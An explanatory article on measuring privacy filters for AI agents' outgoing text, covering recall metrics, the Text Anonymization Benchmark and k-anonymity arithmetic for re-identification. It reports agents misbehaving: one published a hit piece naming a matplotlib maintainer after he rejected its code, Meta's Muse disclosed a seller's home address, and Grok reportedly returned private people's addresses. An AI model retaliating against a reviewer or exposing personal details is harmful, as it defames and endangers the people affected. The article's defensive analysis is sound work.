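# Measuring filter recall on quasi-identifiers and re-identification risk

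## Outbound filters, identifying details and recall

An outbound filter is software that reads a draft an AI agent is about to publish and then passes, edits or blocks it. The agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a post to a website, and observes the outcome until it finishes its task. Developers use outbound filters to keep personal data out of public view, and they usually describe a filter's quality by its recall, the share of names, numbers, dates and similar details that it catches. To measure recall, someone first marks these details in a set of test texts, so a high figure means that the filter caught most of the marked details. A reader may still be able to work out who the filtered text is about, and measuring that risk takes other methods.

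### What a filter takes in and returns

The filter checks the draft and then passes it unchanged, edits it, or blocks it from going out. It passes the draft if it detects no personal data. When it edits, it replaces each detail it has found with a mask such as "[date]" or with something vaguer, such as "1987" for "14 March 1987".

The long-established design for an editing filter is named entity recognition, in which a trained model finds and masks text in categories such as names or locations (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, *RAT-Bench*, 2026). Many tools add hand-written rules and pattern matching. Newer tools give the whole text to a large language model and instruct it to mask or reword whatever identifies someone. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model for detecting and masking personal data, with weights that anyone can download. Checks can also cover an agent's actions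 in general. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before the company's always-on agents, called dots, take an action.

A blocking filter makes one decision per draft, so it can hold back every identifying detail by recognising just one. An editing filter has to find them all, because any it misses are sent. Most published recall figures are for editing, and readers can infer little from them about how often a blocking filter would have stopped the same texts.

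An outbound filter's recall describes only the published text, so even a perfect filter covers only part of what an agent discloses. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, that when language models only answered questions, a developer could enforce privacy at one place, the final answer. An agent also sends search queries, passes data to other programs, writes to a memory that lasts between sessions and exchanges messages with other agents. For example, a search query containing someone's name and illness has left the system before any draft exists.

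### Agents that research people and publish

Agents now do research that once took a paid investigator. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read the dossier on themselves rated it highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work it would take was 30 hours. In one case the agent worked out a home address from the person's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and the house number. The participant commented, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet".

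An agent that can also post to the web can make such findings public. In the best-documented case, from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python graphing library, closed a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in any new code. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent searched his past contributions and the wider internet for information about him, then published a blog post with his full name in the title. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened and insecure. He told WTOP, in *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026), that the agent had combined his personal information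 with invented details.

This account comes from Shambaugh, the person attacked, but he links to the post and quotes it at length, so its existence and content are not in doubt. In a follow-up, he wrote that a human might have prompted the attack or the agent might have produced it unprompted. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of a later post by Shambaugh, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software.

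A filter between the agent and the blog would have received the same draft either way. Masking the name would probably have done little to protect him, since the post also mentioned the rejected contribution to matplotlib, and anyone could look up who had closed it. A filter for personal data also doesn't check whether an accusation is true. Of the three results, only blocking the whole post would have protected him.

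### Details that identify

A direct identifier, such as a full name or an email address, identifies a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a postcode, a birthdate or an occupation, is a detail that many people share but that can identify someone when combined with other details. Krčo and colleagues call quasi-identifiers "indirect identifiers".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example of how combined details can identify someone in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it adopted for public consultation in July 2026. Many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, so neither detail identifies anyone by itself. But only one person in a suit has a dog, so the two details together identify that person. The same two details would not single anyone out in a whole city, so whether a combination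 identifies someone depends on the group of people a reader has in mind.

Re-identification means working out which real person a text describes. For example, a reader could re-identify the writer of an unsigned account by "the only dentist on the island" by looking up the dentist's name. Attribute inference means working out a detail about a person from context, whether or not the person is identified. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built sometimes inferred a person's time zone from Git commits, which are time-stamped records of changes to code, although none of the commits included a statement of where the person lived.

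Attribute inference often supplies information needed for re-identification. In an example from *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a user posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and calls the work a "first paper". The same user praises the food near campus in another post, and the platform displays the user's region. An agent can infer the campus from the second post, then check the conference's public list of accepted papers, which gives titles, affiliations and author order. Each post is harmless on its own, and a filter that searches drafts for the names of people and universities would find nothing to remove in the remark about food.

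The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), takes account of such combinations. Article 4(1) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, meaning someone who can be identified "directly or indirectly". It lists names, identification numbers and location data only as examples. *DPO Handbook* (Korff, 2025) quotes the article alongside Recital 26, which requires anyone judging whether a person is identifiable to consider every means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, such as singling them out. A fixed list of data types could not settle whether someone is identifiable, because a postcode may identify one person and leave another hidden among thousands.

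The likely readers of a text also matter in law. The EDPB cites a case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a press release contained personal data. The release was meant for journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than most people, so the court assessed it from their position. A post on the open web has at least as wide a readership. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, and the cost and time of an investigation help determine this. If agents investigate at one eighteenth of the earlier cost, means of identification that once seemed too expensive to be likely may now count.

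### Recall and precision on an example draft

Suppose a person has marked 20 personal details in a set of texts and a filter masks 18 of them. Its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. If the filter also masks six harmless phrases, such as product names, it has masked 24 phrases in all. Its precision, the share of masked phrases that are personal details, is 18 out of 24, or 75 per cent. A recall figure needs a precision figure beside it because a filter that blanks out every word has perfect recall but useless output.

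Recall gives every marked detail equal weight. Krčo and colleagues object that a tool can score well by removing details that do little to identify anyone, such as gender or residence in a populous area, while missing a date of birth or residence in a small place. A filter with 90 per cent recall may therefore still leave in the details that identify people.

The following draft is a small example of the problem. An agent that handles support requests for a booking website is about to post it to a public bug tracker. The person, postcode and email address are invented.

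> Robin Ashdown reports that the booking form rejects valid entries. The form refused Ashdown's entries for birthdate, 14 March 1987, and postcode, LS6 3KV, but accepted the occupation, veterinary nurse. Ashdown got the same result in a second browser. Questions about the fault can go to Ashdown at r.ashdown@example.org.

In the draft, the name occurs four times, and the email address, postcode, birthdate and occupation occur once each. A span is a continuous stretch of text marked as one mention of a detail, and an entity is a detail together with all its mentions, so the draft contains eight spans and five entities. The name and email address are direct identifiers, and the other three entities are quasi-identifiers.

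Now suppose a filter removes every mention of the name and the email address and leaves the rest. If the person who prepared the test marked only names and email addresses, the filter's recall on this draft is 100 per cent. If that person marked all eight spans, recall is five out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. The published text is the same in both cases and describes a veterinary nurse, born on 14 March 1987, with the postcode LS6 3KV. A full British postcode usually covers part of a single street, so a neighbour or a colleague might well recognise the person, and neither percentage measures how likely that is.

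### Unnamed people identified, named people exposed

The filtered fault report shows one way a filter can fail, since a reader can still tell who the text is about although it names nobody. This can happen even when the filter works as designed. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of re-identification by an agent with web search, describes removing explicit identifiers as the standard practice when organisations release large text datasets. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) finds this insufficient when an agent can combine the remaining quasi-identifiers through search.

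A different failure occurs when a text names a person and also discloses private details about them. The booking website might want to thank Robin Ashdown by name for reporting the fault, and Ashdown might be glad of it, but posting Ashdown's birthdate and postcode beside the name would still be a mistake. The name already identifies Ashdown, so the harm comes from the other details readers learn.

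Two recent cases concern home addresses. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge, and the buyer appeared outside the house late at night (Grantham-Philips, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, 2026). Although the agent sent the address to one person rather than publishing it, a filter on outgoing text would still have had to either block the address or let it through. In the second case, the technology blog Futurism tested the chatbot Grok by entering the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok reportedly returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them (Sherman, *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, 2026).

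Re-identification scoring measures only the failure in which an unnamed person becomes identifiable. Of the drafts that identify someone before filtering, the simplest version measures the share that no longer do so afterwards. If a draft names its subject on purpose, the filtered text still identifies that person, so the score is the same whether the filter removed the home address or left it in. The Robb case would count as a failure even if Muse had withheld the address, as long as the message still showed his name.

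Measuring a named person's exposure requires counting the private details that remain beside the name and judging which of them belong there. Lahjouji and Colaco describe the principle of contextual integrity, under which the acceptability of a disclosure depends on the context, the sender, the recipient and the norms that govern such exchanges. A buyer who has agreed a purchase with a seller may need the address to collect a keyboard, but readers of a public fault list do not. A scorer who marks details by type alone would treat the address the same way in both texts.

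One failure can also lead to the other. Once a reader has recognised the veterinary nurse in the filtered report as Robin Ashdown, everything else in the text becomes information about Robin. That is hardly serious when the report is about a fault in a booking form, but in a post about an illness or a debt, a filter that left in a postcode and a birthdate would expose a private matter.

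## Scoring by token, span and entity

The usual way to measure an editing filter is to compare its choices with those of human annotators. The annotators read a set of test texts and mark every personal detail on an agreed list. The filter processes unmarked copies of the same texts, and a program compares the two sets of marks to calculate recall and precision.

Many papers combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A filter with 90 per cent recall and 75 per cent precision has an F1 of 0.82. A filter with 75 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision has the same F1, although it misses two and a half times as many details. F2 = 5PR / (4P + R) gives recall more weight, so the first filter scores 0.87 and the second 0.78. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, report that several researchers have proposed F2 for anonymisation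 because protecting people matters more there than keeping the text intact. F2 remains less common than F1. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe using F2 to help choose the filter's settings, but their benchmark results give only F1.

### Matching rules

The comparison needs a rule for what counts as finding a detail. Suppose an annotator marked the birth date "14 March 1987" and the filter masked only "14 March". Token scoring counts each word, or part of a word, separately, so the filter gets two out of three. Exact-span matching gives it no credit because the boundaries differ. Partial-overlap matching gives full credit for any shared text, although readers can still see the year.

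Exact matching can also be too harsh. If the annotated span is "14 March 1987", a filter that masks "born 14 March 1987" scores zero even though it leaks nothing. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) used overlap matching to compare three detectors because boundaries are often ambiguous, for instance whether "South Brandytown, PA" should include the state. They call their figures an "optimistic upper bound" on how well the tools would redact.

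The scoring rule affects published results. On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in several languages, de Bourcy and colleagues give Privacy Filter an F1 of 0.960 by token and 0.926 by span. On passwords and keys in program code, its F1 is 0.842 by token and only 0.617 by span, which they attribute partly to boundary differences. OpenAI's announcement of the filter reports 98.04 per cent recall on PII-Masking-300k without naming the unit, but the model card lists the matching figure as token recall.

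Many scorers also require the filter to give each detail the right type, which matters little if the filter masks every type. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test on messy text, the small language model Qwen2.5-3B had a recall of only 54 per cent on credit card numbers, because it labelled nearly half of them as US Social Security numbers. A filter that masks both types would still have removed the mislabelled numbers. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring the share of identifying characters that a tool redacts, whatever label it gives them, and reporting label accuracy separately.

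### The example draft under each count

The fault report about Robin Ashdown contains 13 words of personal detail. The filter that removes only the name and the email address gets these scores:

| What the scorer counts | Marked | Masked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (here, whole words) | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Spans | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Entities | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Direct identifiers (entities) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
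| Quasi-identifiers (entities) | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Spans, if the label list has only names and emails | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Span recall is higher than entity recall here because the filter gets credit for each of the four mentions of the name, which together outweigh the postcode, birthdate and occupation.

Span recall can also be high when a filter fails to hide a repeated name. Suppose a better filter masks everything in the draft except one occurrence of "Ashdown". Its span recall is seven out of eight, or 87.5 per cent, but readers still learn the surname. Under entity recall, the name counts as missed, so the filter scores four out of five overall and one out of two on direct identifiers.

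### The Text Anonymization Benchmark

Pilán and colleagues built the Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB) to measure how well a tool hides a person's identity. Earlier benchmarks had mostly measured how well a tool finds predefined types of data. TAB consists of 1,268 English-language cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court publishes its judgments with real names and long accounts of people's lives, so the texts are realistic and free to share.

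Twelve law students at the University of Oslo spent about 800 hours on the annotation, an average of 22 minutes per case. Each case came with the name of one person to protect. The students first marked all personal information, correcting and adding to marks from an automatic tool. They then decided whether each mention had to be masked to conceal that person's identity and, if so, whether it was a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier. A detail counted as a quasi-identifier if a motivated outsider could plausibly learn it from public sources, including the web. These sources excluded the judgment itself, since anyone could find the original by searching for a phrase from it.

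The students also flagged confidential facts, such as illnesses and political opinions, and linked mentions of the same entity, such as "John Smith" and "Mr Smith". Finally, pairs of students reviewed some of each other's masked texts. When in doubt, they tried to re-identify the person on the web.

Of the 155,006 mentions in the corpus, the students marked 4.4 per cent as direct identifiers and 63 per cent as quasi-identifiers, and left the rest readable. Quasi-identifiers therefore make up about 94 per cent of the mentions that need masking. If the scorer pooled the two kinds, a filter could miss every direct identifier in TAB and still reach about 94 per cent recall.

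The students agreed less on what to mask than on what type of detail they were looking at. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.67 for the type and 0.46 for the choice between direct identifier, quasi-identifier and no mask. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because when an employer and a town identify someone only in combination, masking either one may be enough. TAB therefore keeps each annotator's marks separate.

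#### Entity recall and weighted precision

TAB's main measure is entity recall:

Entity recall = Σ 1(T ⊆ M) / N

T is the set of tokens that make up all the mentions of an entity in a document, and M is the set of tokens the filter masked there. The term 1(T ⊆ M) equals 1 if the filter masked every token in T and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every entity each annotator marked in every document, and N is the number of terms in the sum. An entity that four annotators marked counts four times, so missing it lowers the score more than missing one that a single annotator marked. Pilán and colleagues calculate the score separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers.

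They pair it with a precision measure that takes account of how much information each mask removes:

Weighted precision = Σ 1(t ∈ A) · IC(t) / Σ IC(t)

Both sums run over every pairing of a masked token t with an annotator, and A is the set of tokens that this annotator marked. IC(t), the information content of the token, is −log Pr(t), where Pr(t) is the probability that a language model assigns to the token given the rest of the document with the masked tokens blanked out. A word that the model can easily predict has low information content, so masking it needlessly lowers the filter's score less than needlessly masking a rare term.

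#### A worked comparison of two tools

The paper works through an invented paragraph about a British researcher named John Doe who brings a case against Sweden. Two annotators both mark the name and the case number as direct identifiers and the date of the application as a quasi-identifier. One also marks "British" as a quasi-identifier, while the other marks "Kingdom of Sweden" and "researcher". Together they make four direct and five quasi-identifier marks.

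Longformer, a language model that the team trained on TAB, masks the name, the case number and the date. Its recall on direct identifiers is 4/4, or 1.0. On quasi-identifiers it is 2/5, or 0.4, because both annotators marked the date. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, masks the name but not the case number, so its recall on direct identifiers is 2/4, or 0.5. It also masks "Kingdom of Sweden" and the date, so its recall on quasi-identifiers is 3/5, or 0.6. If every token has equal weight, precision is 1.0 for Longformer and about 0.73 for Presidio.

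Presidio has the higher recall on quasi-identifiers, but only its version exposes the applicant, because it leaves in a case number that anyone can look up. The two recall figures should be read together, starting with the one for direct identifiers.

The quasi-identifier figure also needs careful interpretation because of the averaging. A filter that copied the first annotator's choices would score only 3/5, or 0.6, because it would miss two entities that the other annotator marked. If the first annotator's masks were enough to hide John Doe's identity, the filter would have fully protected him despite that score. Only a filter that masks everything any annotator marked can reach 1.0, and it may lose precision by doing so.

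Results on the real test cases show why the split matters:

| Tool | Token recall | Entity recall, direct | Entity recall, quasi | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained to find named entities | 0.906 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.515 |
| Presidio, default settings | 0.707 | 0.460 | 0.758 | 0.790 |
| Longformer, trained on TAB | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.850 |

Presidio had a token recall of 0.707 but left more than half of the direct identifiers unmasked. It missed every court case number because it has no rule for them. RoBERTa caught the case numbers only because they happened to fit a general category for numbers, and much of what it masked did not need masking. Longformer scored best in every column, though it had the advantage of training on other cases from the same court, annotated in the same way.

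### Benchmarks published in 2026

Newer benchmarks cover more languages and types of data than TAB, but they mostly return to scoring listed types. For *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 13,427 records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal detail. They tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records and found that the ranking depended on the matching rule. When partial overlap counted as a match, Privacy Filter scored an F1 of 0.512, against 0.320 for GLiNER, a model that finds whatever categories a user names. When only exact matches counted, GLiNER led by 0.293 to 0.171. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, came first under both rules, with 0.636 for partial overlap and 0.602 for exact matches.

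REDACT also breaks recall down by sensitivity. Presidio found 23 per cent of low-tier details and 7 per cent of high-tier ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 per cent of high-tier ones. These tiers are only a rough guide to re-identification. The low tier holds quasi-identifiers such as city and job title, but date of birth is in the high tier with religion and medical information, so neither tier's recall measures recall on quasi-identifiers. The tiers are also hard to assign. Two people who checked a sample of 510 details agreed on the tier for 90.5 per cent of them, but kappa was only 0.25 because most of that agreement could arise by chance.

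Some of the misses REDACT counts would harm nobody. It marks placeholders such as "[NAME]" as details, although the text already hides the value. It also marks each full name three times, as a whole, as a given name and as a surname. A match requires the same type, so a filter that masks the whole name under one label can miss two of the three marks even though it hides the entire name.

At the other extreme, a narrow list can produce a perfect score. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared four filter designs on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal values. One used only regular expressions, which are patterns for things like phone numbers, and a rule that removes the CV owner's name. It caught 800 values (88.9 per cent), and all 100 it missed were names of people listed as references. Presidio, with the same rule and some added patterns, caught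 all 900, as did the other two designs, which combined patterns with a model for finding names.

The scoring was strict, since a value counted as leaked if it survived anywhere in the text. But city, state and employer were on a separate list of terms that the filter had to keep, and a filter that removed them would have been penalised for damaging the text. The filtered example in the paper still shows a warehouse associate in Memphis who has driven a forklift for a named company since 2021. A former colleague might recognise that person, even though recall is 100 per cent. The team sensibly kept these details because the next program in the chain needs them to write a job profile, but an agent's public post may not need them. The team also warns that the CVs are short and uniform, and expects all four designs to miss details in real text.

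*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets into one benchmark with 48 entity types, and counted a detection as correct only if it had the exact boundaries and the right type. Presidio had the best F1 of the eight systems tested, at 0.14. About a quarter of the mentions in the test sample (873 of 3,383) were financial reporting terms such as revenue and assets, which aren't personal data.

These tests together give Presidio a recall anywhere from 13 to 100 per cent:

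| Test texts | What counts as caught | Presidio's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic CVs, with extra rules added | The value appears nowhere in the output | 100% |
| Template sentences, clean | Any overlap, with the right type | 89% |
| Template sentences, messy | Any overlap, with the right type | 78% |
| Court cases in TAB | Each marked token | 71% |
| Ten merged datasets in PIIBench | Exact boundaries and the right type | 13% |

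The texts, types and settings differ along with the matching rule, so the table can't show how much each contributes. A recall figure for Presidio is therefore almost uninformative without a description of the test behind it. Privacy Filter's recall also varies. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 benchmarks with exact-span matching and found recall of 85 per cent on one synthetic dataset of personal data but 49 per cent on English financial documents, where it missed things like employer names in running prose.

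### The effect of the label list

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, isolated the effect of labels by scoring the same outputs on the same texts against both original and new labels. They wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of identifier, had a language model relabel two public benchmarks to match, and scored each detector on whether it flagged a given type as present in a text. Their own detector's recall on Social Security numbers was 92.3 per cent under the new labels and 23.7 per cent under the original ones.

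Most of the gap came from details that the original annotators had labelled without any supporting context. For instance, they labelled "YV9022888" as a passport number in a request to bring it, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When two other language models compared the labels on a sample of these disagreements, they chose the new ones about 70 per cent of the time. This suggests that the new labels describe the text better, but a cautious outbound filter might still reasonably mask an unexplained code, and it would get no credit for that under the new labels.

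Labels matter most for quasi-identifiers, because developers often leave them out of a filter's categories. Privacy Filter has eight categories, including private addresses and dates, but none for occupation. When de Bourcy and colleagues scored it on PII-Masking-300k, they first dropped the benchmark categories that didn't match any of those eight. Under the same scoring, a filter that masked the name, email address, postcode and birthdate in the fault report would get 100 per cent even if it left "veterinary nurse" in the text. This is a fair test of whether a tool does what its developers designed it to do, but measuring what the tool leaves behind requires including the missing categories.

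### What span scores find and miss

The main advantage of these methods is that they take little work to repeat. Annotation takes time, but once it is done, a program can rescore the filter after every change and will return the same result for the same output. Nobody has to hire investigators or run a model that tries to identify people.

Developers can also use the scores to locate faults precisely enough to fix them. Pilán and colleagues found the missing case numbers by breaking down the results by type, and a developer could write a pattern for these in minutes. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation cut Presidio's recall on names only from 97 to 95 per cent, but its recall on locations from 73 to 46 per cent. In a test with simple synthetic sentences, de Bourcy and colleagues measured Privacy Filter's recall on private dates at 89 per cent when a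 clue to the category came just before the date, 50 per cent when it came after, and 22 per cent without a clue. Recall on private addresses never rose above 41 per cent. Birthdates and addresses are common quasi-identifiers, but this weakness is not visible in the headline figure of 98 per cent.

Krčo and colleagues point out that recall weights all identifiers equally, a problem that remains even when the set of marks is complete. TAB reduces it by separating direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers, but within each group a common value still counts as much as a rare one, so missing "nurse" lowers a filter's score as much as missing "lighthouse keeper".

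Scoring each mark separately doesn't measure the risk from combinations of quasi-identifiers. Suppose two filters both mask the name and email address in the fault report, but one also masks the occupation and the other masks the postcode. Both have a recall of one out of three on quasi-identifiers. The first leaves a birthdate and a full postcode, which very likely fit only one person. The second leaves a birthdate and the occupation of veterinary nurse, so the person could live anywhere in Britain and would be much harder to find. To capture this difference in risk, a scorer has to estimate k, the number of people who fit the remaining details.

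Vague replacements cause a similar problem. If a filter changes "14 March 1987" to "1987", a program that searches for the original date will not find it and will count the detail as caught. It would score "March 1987" and "[date]" the same way, although they reveal very different amounts of information. TAB has no measure for this either, and Pilán and colleagues leave such replacements to future work.

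Finally, annotators can mark only what a text states. Someone who writes about coming home from the surgery covered in cat hair strongly implies that they work at a veterinary practice, but no phrase in the sentence is a job title. TAB's guidelines exclude pronouns, so a filter can get full credit for removing the word "male" from a judgment that says "he" throughout. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of token and entity recall, and reuses TAB's court cases to test what a model can infer from them.

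## Counting the people who fit a postcode, birthdate and occupation

Counting k, the number of people who fit a description, comes from research on publishing tables of records, such as hospital visits, in which each row describes one person. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, calls a table k-anonymous if every combination of values in its quasi-identifier columns occurs in at least k rows. She credits the name to Pierangela Samarati, her co-author on an earlier version of the work.

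Her example is a table of 11 patients with columns for race, birth year, sex and the first four digits of the ZIP code (the US postcode). Every combination occurs at least twice, so k is 2. Someone who knows all four details about a patient still can't tell which of the two or more matching rows belongs to that patient.

A Massachusetts agency believed its insurance records on about 135,000 state employees and their families were anonymous, so it gave them to researchers and sold a copy to industry. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for 20 dollars, which let her match the two sources on ZIP code, birthdate and sex. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birthdate, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his ZIP code.

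### From a table to a single text

A draft about one person is like a table with one row, so k would always be 1 if the scorer counted rows, and it has to count people in a population instead. Sweeney described such a model, k-map, which requires each released row to fit at least k real people, whether or not they are in the table. She found it hard to apply because a data holder rarely knows what outside sources contain, so she required k matching rows inside the table, which the holder can check.

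It is also better to count matching people in the whole population than in the dataset alone. El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011), in *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, point out that a record can be unique in a dataset while several people outside the dataset share its details. A reader who finds that record can't be certain whose it is. But if only one person in the population fits, any record with those details must belong to that person.

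In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) use language models to estimate k, the number of people who fit a description, for Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. They define k as n × p, where n is the population size and p is the probability that a member of the population fits every detail in the text. For rare descriptions, n × p can fall below 1, even though the person described always fits. For small groups, it is clearer to calculate the expected number of other people who fit, (n − 1) × p, and add one for the person described.

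### Masking one detail at a time

Suppose an American version of the fault report gives a ZIP code, a birthdate and an occupation. Assume that:

- the ZIP code has 10,000 residents;
- birthdates spread evenly over 80 years, which makes 29,200 dates without leap days;
- one person in 500 has the occupation;
- the United States has 340 million people;
- the three details are independent, so that people in every ZIP code and of every age are equally likely to have the occupation.

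The expected number of others who fit is then a matter of division:

| Detail masked | Calculation | Others expected to fit | Recall on quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 ÷ 29,200 ÷ 500 | 0.0007 | 0% |
| ZIP code | 340,000,000 ÷ 29,200 ÷ 500 | 23 | 33% |
| Birthdate | 10,000 ÷ 500 | 20 | 33% |
| Occupation | 10,000 ÷ 29,200 | 0.34 | 33% |

When the text contains all three details, the chance that another person fits them is less than one in a thousand. If the filter masks only the ZIP code or only the birthdate, at least 20 other people also fit. If it masks only the occupation, the person is probably still the only match. The filter's recall is the same whichever one of the three details it masks.

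The difference arises because some details match far fewer people than others. The ZIP code cuts the population by a factor of 34,000, the birthdate by 29,200, and the occupation by only 500. When a filter masks a detail, it multiplies the number of other people who fit by that detail's factor.

The same arithmetic works when the filter replaces a detail with a vaguer one. If it changes "14 March 1987" to "1987" but leaves the ZIP code and occupation, about 125 residents of the ZIP code share the birth year, and on average 0.25 of them also share the occupation. The edit multiplies the average number of other people who match by 365, but the person is still probably unique.

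### When details go together

The calculation treats the three details as independent, but in real data they seldom are. Children and most retired people have no occupation, so people with one were born in a narrower range of years. If everyone with the occupation in the example is between 20 and 64, they share 16,425 possible birthdates instead of 29,200. Masking the ZIP code then leaves about 41 other people who match, compared with the earlier estimate of 23.

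Age and place are also linked. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes ZIP code 11794, home to a university in New York State. In the 1990 census it had 5,418 residents, of whom 4,666 were aged 19 to 24. If all residents' birthdates were spread evenly over 80 years, each resident would share a birthdate with about 0.19 others. But those aged 19 to 24 had only 2,190 possible birthdates, so each shared one with about 2.1 others. For the 752 residents of other ages, the average was about 0.03. A single estimate for the whole ZIP code would overstate the risk for residents aged 19 to 24 and understate it for everyone else.

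ZIP code 60602 in Chicago was mainly a retirement community, with fewer than 12 residents under 65. A text that placed a 40-year-old there would have left at most 11 candidates, even without a birthday.

Krčo and colleagues give the example of a 50-year-old male chief executive, who is harder to re-identify than a 30-year-old female one because more chief executives are 50-year-old men than 30-year-old women. Multiplying separate rates for age, sex and occupation would give almost the same k for both.

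Overestimating k is the more dangerous mistake for someone who has to approve a filter. Multiplication overestimates k when details rarely occur together, as with a young woman who runs a company, because fewer people share her details than the estimate suggests. When details often occur together, multiplication underestimates k, and the filter may remove more than it needs to.

### How many people are unique

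Sweeney used 1990 census data to estimate how many Americans were likely to be uniquely identified by ZIP code, birthdate and sex. For each of eight age groups in each ZIP code, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birthdate. Ages 19 to 24, for instance, allow 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a group had no more residents than combinations, she counted all its residents as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none. The total was 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87 per cent. With the town or city in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53 per cent.

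Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with the 2000 census, which gave the number of men and women at each year of age in 33,233 ZIP code areas. The census doesn't publish exact birthdays, so he assumed that births spread evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and age live in an area, the expected number of days on which exactly k of them were born is:

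f(k) = C(n, k) × 365^(1−n) × 364^(n−k)

If birthdays are spread evenly over 365 days, the expected number of people in a group of n who share their birthday with nobody else in the group is n(364/365)^(n−1). Among 100 women of the same age in one ZIP code, that is about 76. Among 400 it is about 134, so the unique share falls from 76 to 33 per cent.

| Details known, with sex | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
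|---|---|---|
| ZIP code and full birthdate | 87% | 63% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| County and full birthdate | 18% | 15% |

Golle got 61 per cent for ZIP code and full birthdate when he used 1990 data, so the ten-year difference doesn't explain the gap. He wasn't certain of the cause, but suspected that it was partly the coarser age groups in the 1990 ZIP code tables. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule probably contributes too. If exactly 4,380 people aged 19 to 24 live in a ZIP code, her rule counts all of them as unique. With random birthdates, only about 37 per cent would be unique, because some combinations would occur several times and others not at all. Golle's 63 per cent is the better estimate for anyone who needs a single figure.

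Golle's result for the whole country also provides a check on the worked example. A ZIP code of 10,000 people is close to the national average, but more people live in large ZIP codes than in small ones. If sex were added to the example, 84 per cent of residents would be unique by ZIP code, birthdate and sex. In a ZIP code of 30,000 the share would be 60 per cent, which is closer to Golle's result.

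People who aren't unique may still share their details with only a few others. Golle found that county, sex and birthdate single out only 15 per cent of Americans, but leave 44 per cent in groups of five or fewer. The risk rises quickly after the age of 50, because fewer people share each birthdate.

Replacing the birthdate with a birth year greatly reduces re-identification risk if the text gives no other identifying details. According to Golle, the median American under 50 shares ZIP code, sex and birth year with about 200 people. An occupation held by one person in 500 would reduce those 200 to an expected 0.4, so his figure doesn't apply to a filter that shortens birthdates but leaves occupations in.

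Smaller postal areas increase the risk. El Emam and colleagues used health insurance records for about a quarter of the people in Montreal to estimate that a full six-character postcode and birthdate alone made about 98 per cent of the population unique. With only the first three characters of the postcode, the share was still close to 80 per cent. The British postcode in the fault report about Robin Ashdown is about as precise as a full Canadian one, so the American example understates the risk to Ashdown.

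### The chance that a match is correct

Someone who isn't unique can still be identified by a lucky guess. If three people fit a description, a reader who picks one at random will be right a third of the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give separate formulas for the two risks:

Uniqueness: ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

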